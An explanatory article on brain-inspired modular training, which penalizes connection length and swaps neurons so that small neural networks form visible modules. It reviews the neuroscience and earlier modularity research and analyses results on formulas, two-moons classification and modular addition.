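# Brain-inspired modular training: penalizing connection length to make neural networks readable

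## Why ordinary networks are hard to read, and what brains suggest

Brain-inspired modular training (BIMT) trains artificial neural networks so that a person can see their structure in a drawing. Liu, Gan and Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced it in *Seeing is Believing* (2023). It gives every neuron a position in space and penalizes long connections during training. On small problems, the neurons then form visible groups. BIMT belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research in which people try to work out what computation a trained network performs, if possible down to single neurons and connections.

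### A small network

A neural network consists of neurons arranged in layers, and each neuron does simple arithmetic. It multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by that connection's weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the standard fully connected network, every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer.

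Suppose an MLP receives four numbers, x1 to x4, and has to output the distance between x1 and x2 and the distance between x3 and x4. Four hidden neurons are enough if the nonlinear function turns negative numbers into zero. Neuron A computes x1 − x2 and neuron B computes x2 − x1. Whichever result is negative becomes zero, so A plus B is the first distance. Neurons C and D do the same for the second pair. The network has 24 connections, and in this solution 12 have weight zero and the other 12 have weight 1 or −1.

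Training starts from random weights and measures the network's mistakes with a training loss, such as the average squared difference between its outputs and the right answers. Gradient descent then works out which direction of change in each weight lowers the loss, moves the weight slightly that way, and repeats this thousands of times. The loss depends only on the outputs, and many different sets of weights give the same outputs. Few of these sets are as tidy as the one above, and each hidden neuron may carry some information about both distances. In *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems*, John Bullinaria, a computer scientist who spent years simulating the evolution of such networks, writes that standard gradient descent normally spreads the hidden layer's work over all its neurons and that "modules do not emerge spontaneously".

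Most interpretability research analyses a network of this kind after it has been trained. Researchers train small models, called probes, to predict some quantity from the neurons' activity, or they change a neuron and observe how the output changes. They usually want to find a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for one behaviour. In the example, A and B with their connections are the circuit for the first distance. They are also a module, a group of neurons with strong connections to one another and weak connections to the rest. A network that consists of modules is easier to study because researchers can examine each module separately.

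Superposition makes networks harder to read. A network can store more features than it has neurons, and single neurons then respond to several unrelated things, so even a perfect wiring diagram would not show what a given neuron represents. Liu and colleagues mention superposition only in passing, as a complication for the field.

BIMT instead uses interpretability by design, which means changing the training so that the finished network is already readable. Only whoever trains the network can do this, and it may reduce accuracy because the training has to serve two goals.

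### Permutation symmetry

We can draw the example with the inputs in a row at positions 1 to 4, the hidden neurons above them in the order A, B, C, D, and each output above the middle of its pair. The connections then form two separate bundles of lines. If B and C swap places, each keeping its connections and weights, the lines cross and the bundles are no longer visible. The network still gives the same outputs for every input, so the loss doesn't change.

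Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer doesn't change what the network computes, a property called permutation symmetry. Four hidden neurons can be ordered in 24 ways and a hundred in about 10^158, but at most a tiny fraction of those 10^158 orders would look orderly when drawn.

The usual penalties do not favor the orderly drawing over the crossed one. An L1 penalty adds to the loss a term proportional to the absolute size of each weight, which thins out the network by driving many weights towards zero. In the example, the sizes add up to 12 both before and after the exchange, so the L1 penalty stays the same. A penalty on length would favor the orderly drawing, which uses 6 units of wire, counting only how far each line runs sideways, while the crossed one uses 12.

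Liu and colleagues conjecture that brains are remarkably modular, and artificial networks less so, because artificial networks have this symmetry and brains, where a neuron's position matters, do not.

The conjecture does not distinguish between two kinds of modularity. Modularity can be anatomical, meaning that neurons that lie close together are strongly connected and do related work, or functional, meaning that neurons fall into groups by what they compute, wherever they lie. In the example, exchanging B and C destroyed the anatomical modularity but did not change the functional modularity. Permutation symmetry therefore easily explains why related neurons do not end up side by side, but it is much less clear that it explains why a hidden neuron should mix two jobs. Ordinary networks also have some functional groups. Liu and colleagues cite several studies that found some, though imperfect,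 modularity after standard training.

### The price of wire in a brain

Santiago Ramón y Cajal, one of the founders of neuroscience, proposed more than a century ago that axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals outward, take the shapes they do to save material and limit delay (Budd, Kovács and colleagues, 2010, *Neocortical Axon Arbors Trade-off Material and Conduction Delay Conservation*).

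A cubic millimetre of cortex contains roughly 100,000 neurons, a billion synapses and four kilometres of axons, according to Chklovskii and Stevens in *Wiring optimization in the brain*. Wire, by which they mean axons plus dendrites (the branches that receive signals), fills about 60% of the volume. Their explanation for this figure shows how one long connection burdens all the others.

Adding synapses and the wire they need makes the cube swell, so every existing fibre has further to go. A longer fibre delivers its signal later unless it is also thicker, and speed grows only with the square root of thickness. Thicker fibres make the cube swell again. If φ is the fraction of the volume that is wire, the number of synapses per neuron is proportional to φ × (1 − φ)^(2/3), which peaks at φ = 3/5. Beyond the peak, more wire means fewer synapses per neuron, which Chklovskii and Stevens call the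 wiring catastrophe. In the same formula, the number of synapses is inversely proportional to the fifth power of the average wire length per synapse. With φ held fixed, 10% more wire per synapse would therefore mean about 38% fewer synapses. This makes the layout of cells important. In the visual cortex of primates, cells serving the left and right eyes lie in separate columns. If mixing them lengthened the average wire, a somewhat bigger brain could not make up for the extra length.

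Chklovskii, Schikorski and Stevens (2002), in *Wiring optimization in cortical circuits*, then measured the share of each component in real tissue and found that wire takes up close to the predicted three fifths of the volume. Their argument rests on delay, volume and the weakening of signals in dendrites, and Liu and colleagues add energy. How a brain balances these factors is unsettled. *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, a study of conduction delays, acknowledges that the exact form of the cost function is unknown. Biology therefore gives BIMT a reason to penalize connection length but does not specify a formula for the penalty.

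Brains also don't keep their wiring as short as it could be. For *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections*, researchers used a computer to rearrange the nodes in two networks, the cortical areas of the macaque and a local network of the roundworm *C. elegans*, without changing the connections. All 50 runs on each network found a layout with less wire. The extra wire probably speeds up processing by shortening the paths between areas. *Brain architecture* (2008) covers an analysis of 95 macaque areas, where some connections span almost the greatest possible distance. When the researchers replaced the long connections with short ones, the average path between areas grew longer.

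Minimal wiring cost does not fully predict the modules, either. *Constraints and spandrels of interareal connectomes* compares the modules of the mouse and fly brains with those of artificial lattices that have minimal wiring cost. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the lattices scored 0.68 for the mouse and 0.62 for the fly, while benchmark models scored 0.84 for both. This is decent evidence that short wiring and modules go together, but much is left for other causes to explain.

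### Earlier networks with a cost on connections

Researchers had applied this idea to artificial networks before 2023. In *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*, Jacobs and Jordan (1992) asked how the modules of an adult brain could arise during development. They trained networks by correcting errors and added a penalty on large weights that was stronger for longer connections. The networks tended to split a task into subtasks. Units came to receive input from, and send output to, small neighbourhoods of other units, and the layout took on features of the topographic maps found in the cortex.

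One of Jacobs and Jordan's tests was the "what and where" task, in which a network has to identify an object on a small grid and report its location. Di Ferdinando, Calabretta and Parisi (2000), in *Evolving Modular Architectures for Neural Networks*, describe the bias as a higher probability of connection between neighbours. They object that Jacobs and Jordan put in part of the answer by fixing the positions of the units by hand, in a way that favoured separate modules for the two halves of the task. The objection is fair, and it applies to any spatial penalty on neurons that cannot move.

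It is also unclear whether modules are worth having. Bullinaria (2001), in *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems*, evolved networks on the same task and found that the result depended on how error was measured. When the networks learned by minimizing squared error, modular designs took over the population. When they learned by minimizing cross-entropy, another standard measure, completely non-modular designs took over, and they learned better. These experiments are good evidence that having two tasks does not reliably produce modules. But they varied only the error measure and the size of the network, with no penalty on connection length, so they don't test Jacobs and Jordan's bias. In later simulations with growing connections, which Bullinaria reviews, modules appeared only after the researchers limited connection length and moved the outputs for the two tasks well apart.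 He cautions that it is hard to tell whether such a structure is the best design or only the best one that the physical limits allow.

*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) is the most thorough of the forerunners. The researchers bred populations of 1,000 small networks for 25,000 generations instead of using gradient descent, randomly mutating the connections and letting the better networks leave more offspring. The task was to detect whether both the left and right halves of an eight-pixel artificial retina contained an "object", meaning one of a set of patterns. In one condition, selection depended only on the share of correct answers. In the other, it also favoured a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, though this criterion applied only a quarter of the time. Before computing the cost, the program moved the hidden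 neurons to the positions that minimized it, so much of the complaint against Jacobs and Jordan does not apply here. Each condition was run 50 times.

| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score Q (median) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with neurons that perfectly solve each half of the task | 0% | 39% |
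| Share of correct answers (median) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Generations needed to adapt from "both halves" to "either half" (median) | 65 | 3 |

The score Q compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected in a random network with equally many connections. The networks under a connection cost were more modular and also slightly more accurate, perhaps because they had fewer connections to get right. Clune and colleagues then mapped which combinations of cost and modularity allow a perfect score, and found perfect networks across the whole range. Selection for correct answers alone therefore did not favour the modular ones, much as an ordinary training loss does not favour an orderly layout. A follow-up paper, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015), found that the same cost also makes modules nest inside larger modules.

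Two of Clune and colleagues' control experiments fail to support Liu and colleagues' conjecture. In one, they penalized the number of connections instead of their length and got similar results. In the other, they shuffled the positions of the inputs so that the pixels of one half were no longer together, and modularity stayed high, at 0.35. Reordering neurons doesn't change the number of connections, so the networks in the first experiment kept their full permutation symmetry. They became modular anyway, so in this setting having few connections was enough to produce functional modules. It may not be enough under gradient descent, since Liu and colleagues found that on one regression problem an L1 penalty alone gave a fairly sparse network that was still not modular. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, a 2025 paper, treats it as an open question whether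 such low-level principles can produce modules without further help, and notes that two earlier studies that penalized connections both needed an extra technique to get modules.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge Clune's line of work but describe their own as closer to modern machine learning. The difference is practical. The retina network's 129 adjustable numbers already allow some 10^90 different networks, and random mutation is a slow way to search through them. Gradient descent calculates which way to adjust every weight at every step, and people use it to train nearly all the networks they want to understand.

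Clune and colleagues also had a different aim, which was to explain why living things are modular. They mention in a single sentence that modular networks are easier to understand, whereas the whole purpose of BIMT is to make networks easier to understand.

Jacobs and Jordan had already combined error-driven learning with a heavier penalty on long connections in 1992. Liu and colleagues do not cite that paper and present their length-dependent penalty as new, so their advance is narrower than they suggest. They add a way for neurons to swap positions during training, so that nobody has to decide beforehand which ones belong together.

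## How the training method works

To the ordinary training of an MLP, Liu and colleagues add three steps: placing the neurons, charging for wire and swapping neurons.

### Placing the neurons

Picture the layers as rows, one above the other, with the neurons of each row spaced evenly from end to end. A connection runs from a neuron in one row to a neuron in the next, and its length is

d = A × |Δx| + y*

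Here |Δx| is how far the connection runs sideways, y* is the gap between two rows, and A sets how heavily sideways distance counts. The length is the weighted sideways distance plus the gap between rows, as in city-block distance, though straight-line distance would also work.

The original formulas stretch each row to a width of A and then multiply the sideways distance by A again, which counts A twice. *Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023), which applies BIMT to networks with feedback loops, avoids this by keeping all coordinates between 0 and 1. The formulas here do the same, so a vertical connection has length y* and one that crosses the whole row has length A + y*.

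The neurons' positions don't affect the network's calculation. A long connection passes on its number as quickly and exactly as a short one, and length is used only in the training loss.

### Charging for wire

The wiring cost is the sum, over all connections, of length times absolute weight, or d × |w|. The weight has to be in the formula because every connection in an MLP formally exists, and one with weight zero is as good as absent. Each bias b, the constant that a neuron adds to its sum, costs y* × |b|, as if it were a vertical connection. The quantity that gradient descent lowers is then

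total loss = prediction loss + λ × (wiring cost + bias cost)

where the prediction loss measures the network's mistakes and λ is the strength of the penalty.

If A = 0, every connection has length y*, and the wiring cost is a plain L1 penalty, y* times the sum of the absolute weights. Doubling A and y* while halving λ leaves the total loss unchanged, so A, y* and λ amount to two choices, one more than in ordinary L1 training.

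Shrinking a weight slightly lowers the length penalty by λ × d times the amount of the shrinkage, so gradient descent keeps the weight away from zero only if shrinking it would raise the prediction loss by at least as much. For a connection five times as long, the rise in prediction loss has to be five times as large. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Seeing is Believing with MIT’s Ziming Liu*, Liu points out that even the shortest connection has some length and therefore disappears if it doesn't improve the network's predictions. He also compares the L1 penalty with a penalty on squared weights, which in his experience shrinks all the weights together but seldom brings a single one close enough to zero to remove. The drawback of L1 is that its pull doesn't weaken near zero, so small weights can bounce back and forth instead of settling.

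An L1 penalty is also the same for one weight of 2 as for two weights of 1 on connections of the same length. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) adapts BIMT to reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards, in this case by playing small grid games. It uses a penalty of log(1 + length × |w|) for each connection instead. At length 1, the penalty is then 1.10 for the single weight and 1.39 for the pair. At equal reward, the logarithmic penalty produced better separated modules than L1 did.

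### Why gradient descent leaves wires crossed

For example, a network might have two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, with each pair at x = 0 and x = 1, and with A = 2 and y* = 0.5. Its task is to copy each input to the output on the same side. Training could find a working solution in which the connections cross. The left input feeds the right hidden neuron, which feeds the left output, and the right input feeds the left hidden neuron, which feeds the right output. These four connections each have weight 1 and length 2 × 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. The other four have weight 0, so the wiring cost is 4 × 2.5 = 10.

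Swapping the two hidden neurons, each with all its weights, makes all four connections run straight up. Each connection then has length 0.5, and the wiring cost is 2. The left input still reaches the left output and the right input still reaches the right output, so the network computes the same function. With A = 0, the cost is 2 both before and after the swap.

Gradient descent can't make this exchange, because it changes weights gradually and the networks in between don't work. Suppose, for simplicity, that the neurons pass on their sums unchanged. If the crossed weights fall from 1 to 0 while the straight ones rise from 0 to 1 at the same pace, all eight weights are 0.5 halfway through. Both hidden neurons then have the same value, and both outputs are the average of the two inputs.

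Every route from the crossed network to the straight one passes through a much higher loss. The two hidden neurons have to swap the signals they carry, and at some point one neuron's signal must be just a multiple of the other's. (The determinant of the weights into the hidden layer goes from −1 to 1, so it has to pass through 0.) At that point the outputs can't recover both inputs. If the inputs are independent, with mean 0 and mean square 1, the squared errors of the two outputs add up to at least 1. With λ = 0.01, the crossed network has a total loss of 0.1 and the straight one 0.02, so gradient descent would have to raise the loss above 1 before it could reach the better network.

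Real networks usually have spare neurons, which offer a way around this obstacle. A spare hidden neuron directly above the left input could take over that input's route with a fifth of the wire length. But a signal gets through only if both the incoming and outgoing weights are nonzero, so raising just one increases the penalty without carrying any signal. In this example, each weight grows only once the other exceeds about 0.2, the ratio of the short length to the long one. When both are smaller, the penalty pushes them back to zero. This probably explains why the length penalty shortens some connections without any swaps, mostly early in training, when many weights are still fairly large.

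Liu ran into the problem with his first network for modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face), which he trained without swaps. He told The Cognitive Revolution that it looked like a flattened DNA double helix, with strands that crossed and then crossed back. Liu and colleagues also show a regression network that kept long connections under the length penalty alone but separated into two parallel modules when swaps were added.

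Crossed wires also make predictions worse, because the penalty shrinks the weights of long connections more. In the example, with λ = 0.01, the crossed network's outputs settle about 1.25% too low, and the straight network's about 0.25% too low. A swap doesn't immediately change the prediction loss, but further training can then lower it. Liu says that swapping lowered the training loss this way on some tasks, but on others did little more than improve the picture of the network.

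### Swapping neurons

Every S training steps, the program pauses gradient descent and goes through the network layer by layer. In each layer it does the following:

1. It gives every neuron an importance score, the sum of the absolute values of all its incoming and outgoing weights.
2. It picks the k neurons with the highest scores.
3. For each of these, it works out the wiring cost after a swap with every other neuron in the layer. It carries out the swap that lowers the cost most, or none if no swap lowers it.

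Neurons with low scores have only very weak connections, so their positions hardly matter. An important neuron can still swap places with one of them.

For L layers of n neurons, Liu and colleagues say a round takes O(nkL) computation, so it grows in proportion to the product of the three numbers. Three layers of 100 neurons with k = 30 need about 9,000 trial swaps, a tiny fraction of the possible orders. Each trial also adds up the two neurons' connections again, so as layers widen, the arithmetic grows faster than the number of trials.

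A search that makes one swap at a time can also get stuck. To exchange two groups of neurons, it may first have to break up both groups, which lengthens the wire, and the rule forbids swaps that do that.

Inputs can also swap positions with each other, as can outputs, and their labels move with them unless the user prevents it. Liu gives the example of a network that only outputs its two inputs in reverse order. It needs two long, crossing connections if the labels are fixed, but two short ones if they can move. Letting the labels move largely answers Di Ferdinando and colleagues' objection to hand-made layouts.

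Liu first thought of letting gradient descent move the neurons, but chose swapping after Tegmark asked him to try the simplest thing that might work. Mészáros, Knight and colleagues later trained neuron positions in *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025). Their neurons communicate by brief pulses, and each pulse arrives after a delay equal to the distance it travels. A neuron's position therefore affects the network's output, so gradient descent on the prediction loss can improve it. In an MLP, signals have no delay, so only the penalty on connection length could move the neurons. It would pull each row into a single point, removing the sideways distance between connected neurons. BIMT prevents this by keeping the set of positions fixed.

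To handle changing distances, Mészáros and colleagues apply the penalty only to the weights, and they divide all distances by the average distance so that the penalty doesn't become stronger merely because the network has spread out. The networks did spread out as the researchers raised the penalty strength, but beyond a certain strength they became very small. The researchers suspect that a network with few connections left relies on long delays, but moving a neuron to lengthen one delay lengthens its other delays too.

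Soligo and colleagues tested what each part of BIMT contributes. They measured isolation, the share of a module's total connection weight that stays inside the module, and how well the modules in the wiring matched groups of neurons with correlated activity. Both the length penalty and the swaps increased isolation, though less so when the penalty was already strong. Only the length penalty improved the match with activity. The swaps therefore seem to help mainly by making the wiring more modular, as one would expect, since they don't change the function the network computes.

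### Settings

Liu and colleagues used A = 2 and S = 200 throughout. The other settings varied with the task.

| Task | y* | k | Steps | Penalty strength λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas; separating two crescents of points | 0.1 | 6 | 20,000 | 0.001 for 5,000 steps, 0.01 for 10,000, 0.001 for 5,000 |
| Modular addition; combining permutations | 0.5 | 30 | 20,000 | 0.1 for 5,000 steps, 1 for 10,000, 0.1 for 5,000 |
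| Small transformer; handwritten digits | 0.5 | 30 | 40,000 | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3, for 10,000 steps each |

In the first row of the table, the penalty on the longest connection is 21 times the penalty on a vertical one of the same weight. In the other two rows it is 5 times as large, at least for networks drawn on a plane.

The penalty strengths differ widely. At its peak, the penalty on a vertical connection, λ × y*, is 0.001 per unit of weight for the formulas and 0.5 for modular addition. *Growing Brains* uses λ = 0.00001 with A = 1. Part of the difference comes from the different error measures used for each task, but applying BIMT to a new task will probably still require a search for a suitable value.

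| Setting | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|
| λ | The network stays dense | The network loses useful information and finally stops working |
| A compared with y* | The penalty acts like plain L1, and position hardly matters | Vertical connections are almost free and survive whether or not the network needs them |
| k | Some important neurons stay in bad places | The search takes longer for little gain |
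| S | Swapping takes up much of the training time | The network settles before swaps can untangle it |

The entries for k and S follow from how the search works. Liu mentions only two values for S, the interval between swaps: 200 and infinity, which means no swaps. Soligo and colleagues used k = 10 in layers of 32 neurons and an S of only 2. They found that the penalty and the swaps together lengthened training by 17%, mostly because of the penalty.

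There is better evidence on λ, the strength of the penalty. In one of the grid games, the player has to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. As Soligo and colleagues raised λ, the networks relied more on the position of the goal and less on the obstacles, until they used the goal alone. Beyond a certain λ, both reward and sparsity collapsed. The stage before the collapse is more worrying for interpretability, because a reader would see a clean, accurate drawing with well-separated modules, but the network it shows would no longer use information about the obstacles.

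Soligo and colleagues also tested the balance between A and y*, in a slightly different form. They subtract a fixed amount from their connection lengths, which range from 1 to 1.41. When they subtracted 1, vertical connections were not penalized and the networks kept many of them. The modules looked well isolated but matched the groups of correlated neurons poorly. They settled on subtracting 0.95, so the longest connection is penalized roughly nine times as heavily as a vertical one, at least for small weights.

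Two of the schedules in the first table raise the penalty tenfold for the middle half of training and then lower it. Liu and colleagues don't explain why, but the likely purpose is for the network to learn the task first, then lose connections, and then recover some accuracy. The schedule for the transformer and the digit network never lowers the penalty, so those networks finish training with the penalty at its strongest.

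Soligo and colleagues begin with no penalty and raise it steadily between 20% and 30% of the way through training, which worked best of the schedules they compared. Later they delete every weight smaller than 1% of the largest in its layer, then finish training without the penalty. The deletion has to come first because all the weights could otherwise grow back once the penalty was gone.

The random starting weights also affect how readable the network becomes. Liu suggests training a hundred networks from different starting points and studying the most readable one. This takes little compute at the size he worked with. KindXiaoming's code page, *Brain-inspired Modular Training (BIMT)*, has one notebook per example, and each runs on a single ordinary processor in minutes or at most hours. For a large model, even a second training run is expensive. Reporting only the best of a hundred networks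 also makes the result look more typical than it is.

Liu also found that he needed 64-bit numbers to make runs on modular addition reproducible. With 32-bit numbers, rounding errors could lead training to a different solution. He attributes this to the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network learns to represent each input symbol. Language models also have token embeddings, which developers usually train at much lower precision.

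### Drawing the result

Liu and colleagues draw the finished network as a connectivity graph, with one line for every weight, blue for positive and red for negative. They divide each weight by the largest in its layer and make the line's thickness proportional to the result, so weak connections are too thin to see. As a check, Liu set these invisible weights to zero in a network trained on formulas, and the outputs stayed the same. Because each layer is scaled separately, readers can use thickness to see which weights matter within a layer, but not to compare layers.

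### Images

Liu and colleagues also trained an MLP on small images of handwritten digits. Putting the pixels in a single row would separate pixels that touch vertically, so they arranged each layer as a flat grid and stacked the grids in three dimensions. Only the distance formula changes, since a connection can now run sideways in two directions. In principle the same approach works in any space that has distances. They turned off swaps for the input pixels, which already have meaningful positions.

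This change is easy, but it doesn't take BIMT very far towards large image models. In an MLP, every pixel connects to every neuron of the first hidden layer, so a photograph with a million pixels needs an enormous number of connections. Convolutional networks avoid this by applying the same small set of weights across the whole image. Nothing in BIMT encourages weights to repeat in this way, as Liu acknowledges in the interview, and he and his colleagues leave combining BIMT with convolutional networks to future work. The drawing is also harder to read, because stacked grids of neurons hide one another.

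### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, need more changes. For each word or symbol in its input, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. The layers run in sequence, each using these numbers as input and adding its output to them. Some layers are small MLPs. The others are attention layers, which move information from one symbol to another and consist of one or more heads that work independently.

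Liu and colleagues apply the length penalty to every matrix of trained weights that multiplies a list of numbers. This includes the query, key and value matrices inside the heads, which they overlay in the same space. The remaining steps of attention have no trained weights, so they are unchanged. The penalty counts each weight once, and Liu sees no extra burden from it as models grow, but the swaps are harder to carry over.

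In an attention layer, the method can swap two neurons within the same head or swap two whole heads. It can't move a single neuron from one head to another, because that would change what the network computes. With two heads of two neurons each, only 8 of the 24 possible orders are allowed. In a large model with many heads, if related neurons belong to different heads, swaps can bring them closer only by moving whole heads.

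The residual stream is a tighter constraint. All layers read from and write to the same list, so its entries must have the same order everywhere. If a swap lowers the wiring cost by 8 units in one layer but raises it by 5 in each of two others, the total rises by 2 and the program rejects the swap. Swaps can untangle each hidden layer of an MLP separately, but a transformer needs one order for every layer, and this compromise is likely to suit each layer less well as the number of layers grows. Liu suspects that this makes the trained network less local and harder to interpret.

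LayerNorm causes a different problem. It rescales the numbers in the residual stream to a standard size before a layer reads them, so even very weak signals come out at full strength. This works against a penalty meant to silence unneeded neurons. The weights that feed the stream can also all shrink in proportion, which lowers the penalty but hardly changes what the next layer receives. Liu and colleagues removed LayerNorm, which worked in a two-layer transformer. Developers of deep transformers generally rely on such normalization to keep training stable, and removing it from an already trained model would change the model's behaviour.

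Liu told The Cognitive Revolution that he saw no obstacle to scaling up BIMT except the difficulty of drawing a large network. His transformer was too small to test this. It had a single head, so the restriction on swaps between heads never applied, and its residual stream had only 32 numbers, so k = 30 covered almost all of it. Covering the same share of a stream of 10,000 numbers would take about 94 million trial swaps per round.

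Liu hoped to apply BIMT briefly to language models that were already trained, rather than train large models from scratch. This would require swaps to be useful late in training. When the interviewer suggested that swaps might matter most at the beginning, Liu tended to agree. He conjectured that a network settles early on one of many possible solutions, and that swaps would help most before it does.

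### Short wires without modules

The wiring cost rewards short connections, but a network can have short connections without having modules. For example, we can compare two designs for two rows of six neurons, with A = 2 and y* = 0.5 as before and all weights equal to 1. In the first, each neuron connects to the one directly above it and to that neuron's immediate neighbours, forming a lattice with no natural boundary. In the second, the left three neurons connect to all of the left three above them, and the right three to all of the right three, forming two separate modules. The lattice has 16 connections and a wiring cost of 12, while the modular design has 18 connections and a wiring cost of 15.4, so the penalty alone favours the lattice.

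The modules must therefore come partly from the task. When a task has separate parts, connections between the neurons that handle different parts don't improve the predictions, so the penalty removes them. The penalty also shortens connections when the task can't be divided this way, so a diagram of the network can look orderly even if its regions don't do separate jobs.

A network can have a high modularity score without having distinct modules. A long lattice divided into a few pieces has most of its connections inside the pieces, wherever the cuts fall, so a score that counts connections inside and between groups can be high. The evidence for a supposed module is more convincing if one particular ability disappears when researchers disable it.

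Liu said in the interview that he was "a little bit worried that locality is not exactly modularity", but was surprised by how well the method worked. He considered adding a modularity measure from graph theory to the loss. He was sceptical because this seemed to him more of an engineering trick, and because such measures don't use position and so give the network no layout a person could look at.

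## What the networks revealed on problems with known answers

Liu and colleagues tried BIMT on a series of small problems. They already knew the structure of most of these problems, so they could check whether each drawing of a network showed it. The trained networks did their tasks well, though some made larger errors than ordinary networks.

### Three formulas

In the first group of tasks, an MLP learns a formula from examples, with inputs drawn at random between −1 and 1. Each formula has a different kind of structure.

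| Outputs to learn | Structure | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| x2² + sin(πx4) and (x1 + x3)³ | Independence: the outputs have no inputs in common | Two separate modules, one for x2 and x4, the other for x1 and x3 |
| x1², x1² + x2² and x1² + x2² + x3² | Shared features: the same squares serve several outputs | One hidden layer with only three active neurons, one for each square |
| √((x1 − x2)² + (x3 − x4)²) | Composition: the sum comes first, then its root | One hidden layer with a single active neuron, which closely follows the sum under the root |

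All three tasks involve squares, which an MLP has no direct way to compute. Its neurons use the SiLU function, σ(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)), which is close to zero for very negative z and close to z for large positive z. Near zero it is roughly z/2 + z²/4, so it already contains a square, and the network only has to cancel the straight-line part. From the first network, Liu and colleagues read off

x² ≈ 1.84 σ(1.53x) − 1.33x

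For small x, the first term is about 1.41x + 1.08x², and subtracting 1.33x leaves little more than the square. The result is rough towards the ends of the range: 0.98 at x = 1 and 0.83 at x = −1, where the right answer is 1 both times. The second network uses three SiLU units for each square:

x² ≈ 0.35 σ(1.41 σ(2.64x) + 1.99 σ(−1.80x + 0.05))

One inner unit responds mainly to positive x and the other mainly to negative x. This version's output is within 0.03 of the right answer at both ends.

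Few trained networks are this readable. Anyone can check these formulas with a calculator, and the formulas explain how such thin networks can still fit the data. But Liu and colleagues picked the three tasks because they have modular structure, so we can't infer from the results what kind of network BIMT would produce for a formula without separable parts.

### Two crescents

In the two-moons task, a network has to separate two interlocking crescents of points on a plane. For the first 1,000 training steps, it mainly learns to fit the points. It then loses connections symmetrically until about step 3,000, while the remaining neurons still feed both outputs, one for each class. After that, the useful neurons feed only one output, and training ends with six useful hidden neurons.

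The lopsided result makes sense because the predicted probabilities depend only on the difference between the two outputs. The network can hold one output constant and vary the other, which probably reduces the total length of its connections.

Liu and colleagues wrote out the whole classifier as a formula. They also set the remaining weights to zero one at a time and redrew the boundary between the classes. Removing any one of these weights could put points on the wrong side, so every connection visible in the drawing is necessary. This test is better evidence than the drawing alone, because a thick line shows only that a weight is large.

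### Addition modulo 59

The most interesting example is addition modulo 59, in which 40 + 30 gives 11. The network trains on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers. Each number has an embedding of 32 values. An MLP with two hidden layers takes the two embeddings and scores each of the 59 possible answers, and the answer with the highest score is the network's prediction. The trained network reached 100% accuracy.

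Researchers already knew that ordinary networks often solve this task by arranging the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. The number a sits at the angle 2πka/59, where the whole number k is called the frequency. Adding the angles of a and b gives the angle for their sum modulo 59, because a full turn returns to the same point on the circle.

Liu and colleagues found that the BIMT network looked like a tree with three roots, which they call modules A, B and C. The embeddings form two-dimensional circles in A and B, and a three-dimensional bow tie in C. Earlier researchers had to find such circles with principal component analysis, a method that picks out the directions in which data vary most. Here each circle was already aligned with individual neurons. Liu and colleagues suggest that the L1 penalty on the embeddings is the reason. This is plausible, because a list of 32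 values with a Euclidean length of 1 has an L1 penalty of 1 if only one value is nonzero, but about 5.7 if all 32 are equally large.

The bow tie is harder to explain. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained ordinary networks on addition modulo 59 and also found non-circular embeddings, including lines and looping curves in three dimensions, which they left for later analysis. A bow-tie curve appears when one coordinate oscillates twice as fast as the other, so module C may combine a frequency with its double, but this is a guess.

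Liu and colleagues then removed the modules one at a time.

| Module removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| A | 15.25% |
| B | 29.33% |
| C | 33.67% |

Random guessing would give 1.7%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the modules cooperate in a way "similar to majority voting for error correction". As further support, they report that networks trained from other starting weights usually had an odd number of modules.

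### Voting or adding

The removals rule out literal voting, in which each module puts forward one answer and any answer with two votes wins. To be right on every pair, such a network would need at least two correct modules each time. With any one module removed, at least one of the other two would still be correct. If both were correct, the network would be right, and if they disagreed, a coin toss between their answers would be right half the time. Accuracy should therefore stay at 50% or more, but it fell to 34% or less whichever module was removed.

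The odd number of modules is also weak evidence. An odd number of voters prevents ties between two options, but with 59 options, three modules can each output a different answer.

A simpler explanation is that the modules' outputs add up. An MLP computes each output score as a weighted sum over the last hidden layer. If the modules stay separate up to that layer, addition is the only way they can combine. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, model the scores like this. For modulus 59, each frequency k contributes

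cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

to the score of the candidate answer c. Every frequency contributes its maximum of 1 at the right answer, while at wrong answers the contributions partly cancel.

We can work out what this predicts, using the frequencies 3, 17 and 44 from one of Zhong and colleagues' networks.

| Frequencies present | Score of right answer | Best wrong score | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single one | 1 | 0.994 | 0.006 |
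| 3 and 17 | 2 | 1.86 | 0.14 |
| 3 and 44 | 2 | 1.86 | 0.14 |
| 17 and 44 | 2 | 1.66 | 0.34 |
| 3, 17 and 44 | 3 | 1.94 | 1.06 |

If a network added perfect cosines, the right answer would always score highest, so the network would still be 100% accurate after losing one module or even two. McCracken and colleagues likewise note that a single frequency can solve the task, but that networks rarely learn such a solution because the right answer's lead is so small. The results of removing modules therefore fit perfect addition no better than they fit literal voting. They do fit a network that adds imperfect contributions, with errors that are small compared with the right answer's lead when there are three modules but large compared with its lead when there are two.

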